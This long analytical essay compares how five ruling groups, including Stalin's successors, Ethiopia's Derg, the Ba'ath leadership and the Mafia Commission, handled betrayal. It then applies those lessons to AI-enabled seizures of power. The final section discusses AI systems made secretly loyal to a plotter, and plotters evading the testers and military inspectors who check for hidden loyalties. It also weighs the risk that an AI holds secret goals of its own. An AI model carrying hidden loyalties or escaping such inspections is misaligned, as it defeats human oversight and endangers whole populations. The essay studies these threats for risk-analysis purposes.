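In the last calculation, whether the generals keep their agreement depends on whether a betrayal can remove a partner for good and on what happens to a plotter who fails. Real ruling groups have differed widely on both. The Soviet leaders after Stalin, Ethiopia's Derg, Iraq's Ba'ath leadership, Brazil's generals and the bosses of the New York Mafia all included men who had ordered or approved killings. In some groups members shot their colleagues, while in others they settled most quarrels with dismissals and pensions.

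### Stalin's men and Beria

In October 1952, Stalin denounced two of his oldest colleagues, Viacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoian, in front of the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally chose the Soviet party's leaders. According to Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), historians agree that Stalin meant to liquidate the older leaders and promote younger men. He died in March 1953, before he could do it.

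The ten men who then took over the Presidium, the Politburo's name at the time, had risen by serving Stalin and surviving him. Torigian describes a meeting in 1957 at which Marshal Georgii Zhukov, the defence minister, accused Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich of authorising the execution of 38,679 people. Zhukov also read from a letter in which a condemned general begged for his life. Stalin had written on it that the general was a scoundrel and a prostitute. Molotov had added that this was completely accurate, and Kaganovich that the general deserved only death. Nikita Khrushchev had run Ukraine during years of mass repression. According to a former secret policeman, the head of the KGB later destroyed the documents that would have compromised Khrushchev. All these men had come through Stalin's purges, which probably selected for obedience to Stalin as much as for ruthlessness.

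Lavrentii Beria, who controlled the political police, was the most feared of the ten, but for sixteen weeks he was also the most obliging. He released Molotov's wife from prison, cleared the name of Kaganovich's dead brother and suggested that the government build country houses for the leadership. He forbade torture and proposed letting Soviet citizens live where they liked. Khrushchev later recalled that if he didn't phone Beria for a day, Beria would call to ask why.

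None of this reassured his colleagues. Beria's police had files on them and could arrest them, and his popular reforms increased the prestige he might use against them. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Khrushchev had warned that he was, and Molotov later said of those warnings, "Foolishness, but we believed it". He explained that they had no time to work out whether Beria was guilty.

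Khrushchev sounded out the others one at a time. He gave up on Kliment Voroshilov, who opened the conversation by loudly praising Beria. Khrushchev said that Kaganovich first asked who else was in the plot and agreed once he heard that it had a majority, but Kaganovich denied this. At a Presidium meeting on 26 June 1953, army officers came in from the next room and arrested Beria, surprising several members, who jumped out of their seats. The plotters moved tank divisions into Moscow, held Beria in a military bunker and never let him address the Central Committee. A special court sentenced him to death, and one of its judges was the general who had arrested him.

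In rough notes for the speech he prepared for the meeting, Georgii Malenkov, the premier, proposed a milder solution, in which Beria would only lose his post as deputy premier and would run the oil industry. Mikoian said he had agreed to that because Beria "might still be useful". But Khrushchev thought that if they had simply raised the question, Beria could have told his guards to arrest them all.

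### Demotions and a pension

Four years later the survivors fell out again. Khrushchev had pushed Malenkov out of the premiership and Molotov out of the foreign ministry. In May 1957 he criticised Molotov in front of a group of intellectuals, many of whom were not even party members. In June, seven of the Presidium's eleven full members tried to remove Khrushchev.

Khrushchev would have lost if the Presidium had made the final decision. But Zhukov said the army would not support Khrushchev's removal, and military planes brought members of the larger Central Committee to Moscow. A delegation that included the head of the KGB and another marshal walked in on the Presidium's meeting. One of Khrushchev's opponents complained that officers had come today and tanks would come tomorrow. When the Central Committee met, Zhukov used the execution documents to turn the debate from Khrushchev's bullying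 to his opponents' crimes.

Zhukov had also offered to arrest the opponents, and Mikhail Suslov, a Khrushchev ally, asked why. Khrushchev scolded a general for moving tanks at night. He never put the losers on trial, and he later told a party congress that Kaganovich had telephoned to beg him not to treat them as Stalin had treated people. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov managed a power station in Kazakhstan and Kaganovich a potash works in the Urals, and all three lived to at least 86.

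Khrushchev went on humiliating his colleagues, including the new ones. At a meeting in August 1964, he told the deputy premier Dmitrii Polianskii that he could not rely on him. Mikoian thought that Khrushchev provoked the plot against him by promising to bring younger men into the Presidium. In October his colleagues voted him out and gave him a pension, and he died in 1971 after dictating his memoirs. Torigian (2022) notes in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* that political scientists and historians have long shown little interest in this episode.

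### Holding character nearly fixed

Nine of the eleven full members of the Presidium in June 1957 had also been members when it had Beria arrested and executed in 1953. Personality traits are fairly stable by definition, so these men had probably not become much kinder in four years. If callousness alone had decided what they did, Molotov and Kaganovich would have been killed too, but both survived. No other case comes as close to keeping the people the same while their situation changed.

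The most important change was probably to the police. After Beria's arrest the leaders cut 8,704 posts from the interior ministry, appointed an army officer as one of its deputy ministers and moved state security into a committee under closer party control. Malenkov said that the committee would no longer watch friends instead of enemies. By 1957 a man who lost office had no armed followers, so the winners could safely let him live.

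Everyone also had something to hide. When Zhukov demanded that Kaganovich face criminal charges, Kaganovich asked Khrushchev whether he, too, had signed papers on shootings in Ukraine. A public trial of the losers could easily have exposed evidence against the winners.

A made-up example shows how such changes could matter even if no one's attitudes change. Suppose a member of the group sees a 20% chance that a colleague will move against him this year. If he strikes first, he has a 10% chance of failing, and he loses 5 points either way for losing an ally and breaking a rule. If losers die, which he counts as a loss of 100 points, he would lose an average of 20 points by waiting and 15 by striking, so he strikes. If losers get a pension, which he counts as a loss of 20, he would lose an average of 4 by waiting and 7 by striking, so he waits. His colleague can make the same calculation, so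 the colleague is less likely to attack too.

Mild penalties also make plotting less risky. Suppose a plotter has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 50 points, an expected gain of 15. If failure means death, a loss of 100 points, the 70% chance of failure gives an expected loss of 70. If failure means a pension, a loss of 20 points, the expected loss is only 14. A group that spares its losers should therefore see more challenges and fewer deaths, which roughly fits Moscow, where colleagues tried to remove Khrushchev twice in just over seven years.

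The plotters of 1964, though, did not assume they would be spared if they failed. When Leonid Brezhnev, a senior member of the leadership who would succeed Khrushchev, heard that the plot might have leaked, he wept and said, "He will shoot all of us." A colleague had to take him to a sink to wash his face. This was eleven years after Beria's arrest and seven years after Khrushchev had spared his opponents.

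The comparison calls for caution for several reasons. Beria was dead by 1957, and he may have been the only man the others could not tolerate. Courts also kept sentencing his associates, including secret policemen, to be shot until 1956. Most of the leaders were over 60 by 1957 and may have mellowed. The men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 were mostly newcomers, so only the contrast between 1953 and 1957 involves nearly the same people.

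The contrast with the 1930s is larger, but it has a different weakness. Molotov and Kaganovich approved death sentences for colleagues under Stalin and very few after he died. His death was the main change between the two periods, and it both altered his subordinates' circumstances and removed his personality from the leadership. The comparison therefore suggests that callous people will stop killing each other when nobody orders it and the losers are harmless, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier killing came from Stalin's personality.

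### Who won in Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet leaders stopped killing one another but did not learn to share power. Most had expected collective leadership after Stalin, and for a short time they practised it. When Chinese hosts asked a visiting Soviet delegation in 1954 who the top leader was, the delegation answered "collective leadership".

Torigian studied two power struggles in Moscow after Stalin and two in Beijing after Mao. He found that the outcomes depended more on personal prestige, compromising documents, which committee got to decide, and who commanded the soldiers and police than on the rewards or policies each man offered his supporters. Scholars such as Bueno de Mesquita would expect the best offer to win, but this explained little. Policy differences were small, and the winners exaggerated them afterwards. Molotov, for example, had a reputation as a hardliner on foreign policy,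 yet he supported putting "peaceful coexistence" into the party's programme.

After Stalin's death, the conciliatory Malenkov lost to Khrushchev, who was brusque and impulsive. Contemporaries remembered Malenkov as a chairman who ran meetings smoothly and never interrupted. He complained when *Pravda* printed his speech at Stalin's funeral more prominently than those of Beria and Molotov. In China, the consensus-minded Hua Guofeng lost to Deng Xiaoping, who believed the country needed a single leader with absolute authority. Torigian concludes that the men with the most aggressive political styles won.

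This supports the first premise of the four-step argument, at least for dominance. It is better evidence than a list of nasty dictators, because it compares winners with the rivals they beat. But aggression was not the only reason they won. Deng had his war record and the loyalty of the generals, and Khrushchev had the support of Zhukov and the head of the KGB. Khrushchev's manner also caused both attempts to remove him. Even Zhukov, who saved him in 1957, had suggested abolishing the post of first secretary and sternly reprimanding Khrushchev. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months after the rescue.

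Torigian calls this kind of politics a "knife fight with weird rules". The rules were vague and nobody could enforce them impartially, but a man who broke them openly lost support, so winners worked hard to make their victories look legal. Losers accepted defeat because they believed in the party and would not risk splitting it, a restraint that a ruling group with no party would lack. Molotov spent years writing to the Central Committee to defend his record, but he never tried to oppose the party from outside.

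### Ethiopia's Derg

In June 1974, units of Ethiopia's army and police sent about 110 delegates to a committee in the capital, which became known as the Derg, Amharic for "committee". The delegates were junior officers, sergeants and ordinary soldiers. Their comrades had chosen them, so they had not had to survive anything like Stalin's purges. In September they deposed Emperor Haile Selassie under the slogan "Ethiopia first" and promised there would be no bloodshed.

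The Derg kept the promise for ten weeks. It had picked a popular general, Aman Andom, as its chairman, and then quarrelled with him, mainly over the war in Eritrea. On 23 November, troops attacked his house and he died there. The same day, the Derg shot about 60 imprisoned officials of the old government.

Another general, Tafari Benti, became chairman, with Major Mengistu Haile Mariam and Major Atnafu Abate as his deputies. In July 1976 the Derg executed Sisay Habte, one of its most prominent members, for plotting. That December, Mengistu's opponents reorganised the committee to reduce his power. Captain Alemayehu Haile, a well-educated police officer who seems to have looked down on Mengistu, became secretary-general and for a few weeks appeared to be the strongest man in the country. But the reorganisation left Mengistu free, with a seat on the committee and armed men who obeyed him. On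 3 February 1977 his guards seized his opponents at the Derg's headquarters and shot Tafari, Alemayehu and several others. In November, Mengistu had Atnafu executed. He ruled alone until 1991, when he fled to Zimbabwe. An Ethiopian court convicted him of genocide in his absence in 2006.

Alemayehu's side tried to leave Mengistu, a dangerous colleague, alive in a lesser job, roughly as Malenkov had proposed for Beria in his notes. Leniency is not always foolish, since Khrushchev spared his opponents in 1957 and came to no harm from them. Unlike Mengistu, however, those opponents no longer commanded any troops.

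The Derg's delegates reached the top by a fairly ordinary route, yet the group began killing almost at once, before repeated purges could have filtered its members. This counts against the idea that only a ruthless contest produces a murderous group. The killing may be explained by the group's circumstances, since it was fighting a war in Eritrea, soon faced urban guerrillas, and had no agreed way to remove a leader. One exceptionally ruthless member might also be enough to explain it.

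### Iraq's Ba'ath leadership

The Ba'ath Party took power in Iraq in a coup in July 1968. Ahmad Hassan al-Bakr, a general with a following in the army, became president. His younger kinsman Saddam Hussein, who had taken part in an assassination attempt on a prime minister in 1959, built up the party's security services. They ruled together for eleven years, while other leaders lost their positions. Some became ambassadors. Hardan al-Tikriti, a former defence minister, went into exile, and gunmen killed him in Kuwait in 1971.

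The partnership between the two men ended without violence. On 16 July 1979 Bakr resigned, officially because of ill health, and Saddam became president. Bakr lived quietly in Baghdad until he died in 1982.

On 22 July, Saddam called several hundred senior party members to a hall in Baghdad and had the meeting filmed. The secretary of the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's highest governing body, confessed to a plot with Syria. Officials then read out names, and guards led the men away one by one while others in the audience shouted their loyalty. A special court sentenced 22 people to death, including five council members, about a quarter of the council. Saddam made surviving party officials join the firing squads.

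Historians generally doubt that the plot existed, but the council's members did disagree. Iraq and Syria had been negotiating a union that might have left Saddam ranking below both Bakr and Syria's president, and some of the victims had reportedly wanted Bakr to stay on. A cautious man in Saddam's place might also have feared for his position, but Saddam already held the presidency and controlled the security services, so he had no obvious need to kill so many people.

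Sharing out the executions gave the survivors and Saddam a shared guilty secret, much as the signatures on old death lists had tied Stalin's men together. Stalin's men all had some hold over one another, but Saddam controlled the police and could use the evidence as he liked. Several men who survived the purge, including Izzat Ibrahim and Tariq Aziz, stayed with him until the American invasion of 2003. The leadership became more durable after the killing, but it now consisted of one ruler and his frightened subordinates. This fits the earlier prediction that a ruler who picks the survivors will surround himself with people who do not threaten him.

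### Brazil's generals

Brazil's armed forces overthrew President João Goulart in 1964 and governed for 21 years. Five generals held the presidency in turn, and four of them handed it over at the end of a term. None of the five killed, jailed or exiled the general before him. Civilian rule returned when the last general's term ended.

These men did have serious disputes. Humberto Castelo Branco, the first president, did not want his war minister, Artur da Costa e Silva, to succeed him, but gave way when much of the army backed Costa e Silva. When Costa e Silva had a stroke in 1969, the three service ministers took over and kept the civilian vice-president from succeeding him. The army then consulted its generals and chose Emílio Médici. In 1977 the army minister, Sylvio Frota, was building support for his own candidacy. President Ernesto Geisel secured the support of the regional commanders,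 then dismissed Frota on a public holiday. Frota called the other top generals to his headquarters, but they went to see the president instead, and Frota retired and wrote his memoirs.

The generals were much harsher to their opponents. Brazil's truth commission identified 434 people whom the regime had killed or who had disappeared. According to an American intelligence memorandum from April 1974, army officers told Geisel, who had just taken office, about the summary execution of more than 100 people in the previous year. The memorandum also states that he agreed such killings should continue for dangerous cases, with the approval of João Figueiredo, his intelligence chief. If the memorandum is accurate, two men who discussed which prisoners to kill also managed an orderly succession, in which Figueiredo followed Geisel as president.

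The army's rules did much to support their restraint towards each other. Presidents served fixed terms. Castelo Branco had introduced a law limiting officers to twelve years as generals, which made it hard to build a personal following among the troops. A disappointed general could also expect a comfortable retirement. The men who became president had come up through decades of examinations, postings and promotions, a route that probably selects less for callousness than a purge does. We therefore cannot tell from Brazil whether the rules would have held back men like Mengistu.

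### The Mafia's Commission

Gangsters are a better test of whether ruthless people can keep agreements. In 1930 and 1931, two Sicilian bosses, Joe Masseria and Salvatore Maranzano, fought for control of New York's underworld. Charles "Lucky" Luciano, one of Masseria's lieutenants, helped arrange his boss's murder. Maranzano then declared himself supreme boss, and within months Luciano's allies killed him too.

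Luciano could have claimed the vacant title but set up a council instead. The heads of the five New York families sat on this council, the Commission, with bosses from other cities such as Chicago and Buffalo. The Commission settled disputes between families and decided whether to recognise a new boss. Nobody was to kill a boss without its permission.

The arrangement worked surprisingly well. No New York boss was killed for almost twenty years. Of the five who headed the families at the end of 1931, four died of natural causes, including Luciano and Joseph Bonanno, who reached 97. Many of them were young when they made the agreement (Bonanno was 26), so old age doesn't explain why they stopped fighting.

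The Commission did not work perfectly. In 1951 Vincent Mangano disappeared, and his deputy Albert Anastasia, who was widely suspected of killing him, took over the family with the Commission's acceptance. In 1957 a gunman wounded another boss, Frank Costello, who retired as a result. A few months later two gunmen shot Anastasia in a barber's chair. In the early 1960s, however, the Commission dealt with a serious threat more gently. Bonanno and a fellow boss, Joseph Magliocco, planned to murder two of its members, but the man they asked to arrange the murders told the intended victims. The Commission fined Magliocco and made him step down. It later removed Bonanno, who retired to Arizona after some years of shooting within his family.

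No court would enforce a contract between gangsters, so they had to enforce it themselves. Each boss had his own armed men, and anyone who attacked one boss risked a fight with the others. The bosses also shared an interest in avoiding wars, which attracted the police and cost money. The Commission survived its members' rivalries, but its power never recovered after federal prosecutors won convictions against several of its leading members in 1986.

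### Comparing the five groups

| Group | Route to the top | Conduct towards outsiders or victims | How disputes ended | How long the arrangement lasted | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders, 1953–64 | Serving Stalin and surviving his purges | Approval of mass executions under Stalin | One killing at the top, then demotions and a pension | 11 years, with Khrushchev increasingly dominant | Army and police support, shared guilt, loyalty to the party |
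| Derg, 1974–77 | Choice by fellow soldiers | Execution of about 60 prisoners, later a campaign of terror | Repeated killings | About 3 years | Very little beyond armed guards |
| Ba'ath leadership, 1968–79 | Conspiracy and a coup | Assassination and repression | Some diplomatic postings, then mass executions | 11 years of shared rule | Kinship, the party and the security services |
| Brazil's generals, 1964–85 | Army promotion and a coup | Torture and killing of opponents | Bargaining, dismissal and retirement | 21 years | Fixed terms, forced retirement and army discipline |
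| Mafia Commission, from 1931 | Crime, and for some the murder of their own bosses | Murder and extortion | Votes, fines and retirement, with occasional murders | Over 50 years | Rival gangs of similar strength and fear of the police |

The groups with the bloodiest origins did not do worst, which counts against the idea that ruthless contests produce people who cannot live together. Stalin's lieutenants and the Mafia bosses had come through murderous contests, yet their later disputes mostly stopped short of killing. The Derg's members had not come through such contests, but three of the four men who served as chairman or deputy chairman between 1974 and 1977 died violently.

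The distribution of armed force fits the record better. Mengistu and Saddam could each seize their rivals in a single day because those rivals had no troops or police near enough to stop them. Beria might have been able to do the same, but his colleagues arrested him first. A sudden seizure was harder in Brazil, where a president needed the consent of regional commanders, and in New York, where each boss had his own gunmen. On this reading, the number of callous members matters less than whether one of them can win suddenly and completely. This agrees with the repeated games, in which even a patient player can be tempted to betray a partner if doing so removes the partner for good.

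Character still plays some part, because someone has to decide to use the advantage. Khrushchev had the army and the KGB behind him in 1957 and sent his opponents to distant jobs, while Saddam chose a firing squad in 1979. Fear can explain Mengistu's first strike in February 1977 better than it explains Saddam's, since Mengistu's rivals had begun to strip him of power.

### How little five cases can prove

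These five groups are a small, deliberate selection of famous, well-documented and varied cases. Other choices could have given a different picture. Argentina's juntas or the Roman triumvirates, for instance, would have added more partnerships that collapsed.

Chance alone could also make a feature seem to explain the killings. Two of the five groups killed several leading members. There are ten ways to choose two groups out of five, so a feature that two groups shared but that made no difference, such as young leaders or a foreign war, would have a 10% chance of matching the two violent groups exactly. With seven unrelated features like this, the chance that at least one would match exactly is about 52%. The explanation based on armed force has a good argument behind it, but so do several others.

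It is easy to infer both character and power from the outcome. Saddam looks ruthless partly because of what he did in July 1979, and experts who later rated his personality knew about it. Brazil's generals seem moderate if we consider how they handed over the presidency, but much less so if we consider the memorandum on executions. We also think Mengistu controlled the guns because we know he won, but Alemayehu, who may have had better information than a historian does, apparently didn't think Mengistu controlled them.

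The witnesses are also unreliable. Much of the evidence on the Presidium comes from memoirs by men who had reason to justify themselves, and much of the evidence on the Mafia comes from informers and retired bosses. Torigian finds that memoirs contradict each other even on who gave the signal for Beria's arrest and whether the Presidium voted. He defends close historical work against political scientists who prefer large data sets, and names Victor Shih among the advocates of systematic data on elite networks. But Shih's review of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* praises its case studies as carefully researched and calls the book a major contribution.

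Finally, all five groups depended on other people. The Derg had more than a hundred members at the start, and the smaller circle at its head needed soldiers to fight its wars. Khrushchev needed pilots to fly in Central Committee members, Geisel needed regional commanders to ignore Frota, and a Mafia boss needed gunmen who would not sell him to a rival. A leader could use these followers to attack a colleague, but they could also refuse, warn the target or change sides. For example, a general who wanted to arrest the president of Brazil first had to find out whether his own officers would obey.

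## Who would rule with AI, and what would restrain them

If a ruler's soldiers were machines and he controlled their instructions, he would not have to find out whether they would obey him. AI might therefore change who becomes ruler and how safe the ruler's partners are afterwards.

### Davidson's argument

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a world taken over by an AI system with one taken over by a person using AI. Davidson released this rough research note in January 2025 and updated it in May. He leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse.

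Davidson argues that the average person is a poor guide to the character of someone who would try to seize the world, because most people would never try. He thinks that people vary enormously in how moral they are, that those willing to take over are more likely to have dark-triad traits, and that this selection effect could be very strong. He adds that people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which he considers less likely in AI systems.

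Davidson also suggests that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on how strongly they are inclined to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's property. He applies this mainly to AI, but if it holds for people too, a successful seizure reveals more about a ruler's respect for rules than about his plans for the world. He could sincerely want everyone to be rich and happy and still break his promises to the partners who helped him seize power.

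Davidson counters his own argument by suggesting that a callous world leader might behave better once his power was secure. Callous people often behave badly because they gain something by it, and a leader with very advanced technology and more wealth than he can use has less to gain. Maner's experiments give this some support, since leaders who could not lose their position did not sabotage anyone.

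### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about this when discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One pointed out that most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with other people. Hitler tried to protect his inner circle while he committed genocide, probably because he needed its help. A ruler who could replace anyone with a machine would no longer have that reason to treat people well, though he would also lose some of his reasons to be cruel.

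The same commenter doubted that people ever have enough. Two hundred years ago, nobody would have called air conditioning a basic need. In a common model, satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so doubling a person's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich they already are.

Suppose three rulers each own a third of everything. Taking the other two shares would triple a ruler's wealth, and in this model tripling is worth as much in a rich world as in a poor one, so abundance alone does not reduce the temptation to betray a partner. But rulers in this model are also cautious. If a failed betrayal would leave a ruler with a thousandth of the total, he should attempt it only if his chance of success is above 84%. A ruler who valued every extra dollar equally would attempt it if his chance were above about 33%.

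If the loser gets a fixed pension instead of a fixed share, growth makes rulers more careful. When total wealth grows tenfold, the threshold rises from 84% to 88%. So wealth may restrain a ruler by giving him more to lose, which supports Davidson's reply a little. But more wealth doesn't satisfy a man who wants to be first, because only one of the three can be first.

Another commenter argued that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want comes from other people, whether love or terrified obedience. A ruler like this would want to keep some people around. It matters a great deal to his partners whether he wants admiration or submission. He may value admiration most from colleagues he cannot command, but if he wants submission, he will find those same colleagues irritating.

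Some commenters found a human ruler less frightening than an AI one because humans die, can change their minds, and have only one body, which others can harm. One commenter thought that no human could dominate humanity without many willing helpers. Others replied that a ruler with very advanced AI might become immortal, protect himself from assassins, and ask the AI how to cement his power. If so, AI could weaken the mutual vulnerability that gave the Mafia's bosses a reason to leave each other alone.

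### Are people who control AI worse than average?

More broadly, *What is malevolence?* predicts that people who control transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, will be substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently.

Part of the argument in *What is malevolence?* does not depend on people with dark traits being more likely to gain power. If ten people controlled such AI systems and each independently had the 4.5% chance of psychopathy estimated for the general population, there would be a 37% chance that at least one had it. The rest of the argument is that dark traits go with seeking, gaining and keeping power. For example, a 2019 study found that all four dark tetrad traits were associated with the motivation to attain power. *What is malevolence?* also suggests that the years around the arrival of transformative AI may be unstable,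 which would favour ruthless people.

However, people who want power may not get it, and psychopathic tendencies are only weakly linked to becoming an ordinary leader. *What is malevolence?* says that parts of its case rest mostly on first-principles reasoning. In its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours also considers it unclear how large the problem is compared with others, and knows of very little work on it.

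The claim also covers very different people, and it is much more convincing about someone who uses an AI company's AI to overthrow a government than about someone who runs the company lawfully. The lawful leader has come through an ordinary, if unusually successful, career, while the person who overthrows a government has also decided to do something that most people would refuse to do.

Such people are also hard to identify by their ideals. According to *What is malevolence?*, dark traits are compatible with genuine moral convictions, and a narcissist may sincerely believe that only he can save the world. A leader who talks about benefiting humanity may mean it and still be a dangerous partner.

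### Three offices and a theft

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. AI systems could be openly loyal to one person, they could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Which of these a plotter needs depends on his current job, Davidson told Daniel Filan in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

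A head of government could act in the open. Davidson imagines an American president who rushes robots into the army during a confrontation with China and insists that they follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Opponents object that he could use them to stage a coup, but he has many supporters and a record of punishing people who resist him, so he gets his way. He then increasingly ignores the courts and the legislature, and sends the robots to clear the streets when people protest. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their rulers have completed at least half the steps to a takeover.

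The head of an AI company would have the best systems from the start, but he could not openly program the army's software to obey him, so he would have to make it secretly loyal. Davidson thinks the ideal conspiracy would include both the team that shapes the AI's goals and the team that tests for hidden ones, although the first team could manage alone if it had access to the second team's tests. Even then, someone might expose the plot five years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the AI. The armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotters would have to build the loyalty into enough of them without alerting military inspectors.

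A military chief who wants to seize power has traditionally needed other soldiers to go along. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to succeed, because nobody wants to fight his comrades or end up on the losing side. Plotters sometimes gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. With robots, a plotter might need only 10% of the force if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Davidson thinks the people who buy the robots and set up their software, such as procurement officials, may be better placed to plant a secret loyalty in the robots than the commanders who use them.

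Someone might gain power by stealing AI, without holding any office. One LessWrong commenter argued that if companies protect their AI badly, it may end up with people who are able and willing to break into a large corporation or a government. Such people would probably be worse than those who would otherwise have controlled it.

The character column in the table is a guess based on what each route requires.

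| Route | How the person reached this position | What the seizure still requires | Who could stop it | Character it would probably favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Elections or a struggle within a party | Openly loyal AI in the army and civil service | Courts, legislators and officers, if they act early | Dominant and untroubled by public criticism |
| Head of an AI company | Founding or running a firm | A secret loyalty in many military systems | Engineers, testers, rival firms and military inspectors | Patient, deceptive and tolerant of risk |
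| Military or security chief | Decades of promotion | Control of a decisive part of the automated forces | Other commanders, procurement staff and the government | Trusted by colleagues but willing to betray superiors |
| Thief | Crime or espionage | A successful break-in and enough computers to run the AI | Security staff and the AI's owner | Bold and contemptuous of the law |

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number very made up.

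### What a quick seizure would select for

Stalin's lieutenants had to survive years of purges. A technical seizure of power could be over in a day, without the repeated purges that can turn a small advantage into a large one. In the earlier example of an elite with 20 ruthless members out of 1,000, four purges raised the ruthless share from about 9% to 34%.

However, decent people may be more reluctant to overthrow a whole country than to join an ordinary power struggle. If half of the ruthless members and only 1% of the others would attempt an overthrow, about half of those who tried would be ruthless, even without purges. If a quarter of the others would attempt it, only 4% of those who tried would be ruthless.

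The strength of this filter probably depends on what excuses are available. A conscientious person might seize power if he believed that someone worse was about to. A race between rival companies or countries makes that belief easier to hold, so it could weaken the filter by bringing conscientious people into the contest. The race would also give them a reason to strike first.

A quick seizure also reduces the need for allies. In the 14-year workplace study, disagreeable people's poor relationships cancelled out what they gained through intimidation. If that loss disappeared and the gain (+0.11) remained, the bell-curve rule implies that people in a one-in-a-million position would on average be more disagreeable than about 71% of the population, compared with 59% under the first study's actual result. The change is noticeable but not dramatic, and this calculation overstates it, because AI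 removes the need for allies only at the end. By then, the head of an AI company has spent years persuading investors to fund him and engineers to stay.

The risk that the AI itself is disloyal could also deter some people from seizing power. Filan suggested that a company head who made an AI secretly loyal to himself should worry that it might have secret goals of its own, and that even a one-in-twenty chance of this should deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that had judged its AI safe enough to release would have little reason to become more worried. But he accepted that plotting would probably make someone want to spread the AI faster, and that fear of a disloyal AI could then hold the plotter back.

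Suppose an executive is deciding whether to seize power with the help of an AI. He rates death at 0, his present life at 90 and supreme power at 100. There is a 5% chance that the AI is disloyal and a 10% chance that the plot fails for some other reason, and either would kill him. His chance of success is about 86%, which makes the attempt worth about 86 to him. That is less than his present life, so he should refuse. An executive who rated his present life at 50 would go ahead. So would one who rated it at 90 but wrongly put the two dangers at 1% and 5%, because he would think his chance of success was 94%. People who attempt such plots are therefore more likely to be overconfident or to find wealth and fame a poor substitute for power.

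Filan also said that someone who stages a coup is probably more bellicose than most people, and Davidson agreed. But the leader's few helpers could be quite different. He might choose engineers for their skill and obedience, much as rulers in the vizier model choose harmless deputies. Unlike those deputies, the engineers could threaten him, because anyone who can make an AI secretly loyal to the leader can also make one secretly loyal to himself. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to get rid of them once he had won.

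### Outside enemies

In Maner's experiments, dominance-motivated leaders stopped undermining a talented member when their group faced a rival, perhaps because they needed the talent. AI could end that need even if the rival remained. In the earlier numerical example, even the moderate leader would remove the talented colleague if AI could do nine tenths of his work.

An enemy may also help someone to take power, as in Davidson's story about the president and China. After a coup, relations with other countries could get worse. Davidson expects an America with many centres of power to treat foreigners fairly well, because its companies would compete to sell them AI and some of its political groups value allies. A dictator could force every company to charge foreigners extortionate prices. This would make him more enemies abroad, but he still would not need his colleagues.

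### Secure positions

If a robot army obeyed only one of three rulers, the other two would be insecure, so the three might program it to require the consent of more than one of them.

| Who can command the army | Can one member attack another? | Can two attack the third? | If one member dies or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | Yes | Yes | The army still works |
| Any two members together | No | Yes | The other two can still use it |
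| All three together | No | No | Nobody can use it |
| Each commands a third of it | Yes, but he may lose | Yes, and they will probably win | The others still have their own forces |

Requiring all three to agree gives the best protection against betrayal, but it lets any member stop the army from acting until the others give him what he wants. Rulers with no outside enemy could put up with that more easily than rulers who expected an invasion. Requiring only two to agree lets two members gang up on the third.

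Human armies cannot reliably follow rules that protect rulers from one another, because soldiers can ignore them. Machines might follow them reliably, so AI could give a group of equals more security than any junta has had. If nobody could override the rules, no member could remove a partner for good, and even quite callous rulers could live together. But someone has to write and maintain the software, and a member who controlled that person could change the rules.

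### Monitoring promises

Davidson suggests that two companies could train AI systems separately and inspect each other's for secret loyalties. The two systems could also share control of a robot, with one steering it and the other able to shut it down. Co-rulers could adopt the same arrangement.

If one inspection misses a hidden loyalty 20% of the time, two inspections whose errors are independent will both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the same team built both inspectors, both may miss the same loyalties, in which case the second inspection would add little.

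AI inspectors could also work constantly and read far more records than human auditors. This would have helped the generals who feared that their partners were secretly recruiting soldiers. But recruiting takes months, while a software update could change the loyalty of an entire army in seconds. Discovering the change a day later would be too late, so the rulers would need a system that blocks unauthorised changes as well as one that reports them.

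### Dependence on followers

Davidson mentions that soldiers who had seized power in Ghana eventually returned it because dissatisfaction was widespread and the country could not function without other people's cooperation. Sufficiently capable AI could replace many of those people. AI would probably weaken this need for cooperation more than it would weaken the other four restraints.

Followers sometimes protect a leader from his colleagues instead of restraining him. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had supported the dismissal, also signed the letter. If AI had been able to do the engineers' work, their threat would have put much less pressure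 on the board, and the board might have kept Altman out.

If machines replaced human followers, a ruler in a small ruling group could no longer count on popular support to save him from his partners, and they could no longer hope that his guards would refuse to arrest them. Fewer people could leak a plot or warn its target. The outcome of a plot would depend more on who controlled the machines at the time.

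Followers would also keep some of their influence until machines can build, repair and guard other machines. Before then, a group that frightens its engineers risks losing the people who keep it in power.

### Good advice

Two overconfident rulers may fight because each expects to win. If both trusted the same AI adviser and it gave them accurate odds, they could often find a division of power that suited both. Davidson thinks a human who took over the world would be more likely than an AI to make disastrous mistakes with threats and commitments, but that a person who followed AI advice could handle them as well as an AI.

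Advice from an AI makes a difference only if the ruler follows it. He can have the AI retrained if he dislikes its answers, and a narcissist might well prefer one that agreed with him. Two suspicious rulers would probably refuse to rely on the same AI, since either might have tampered with it.

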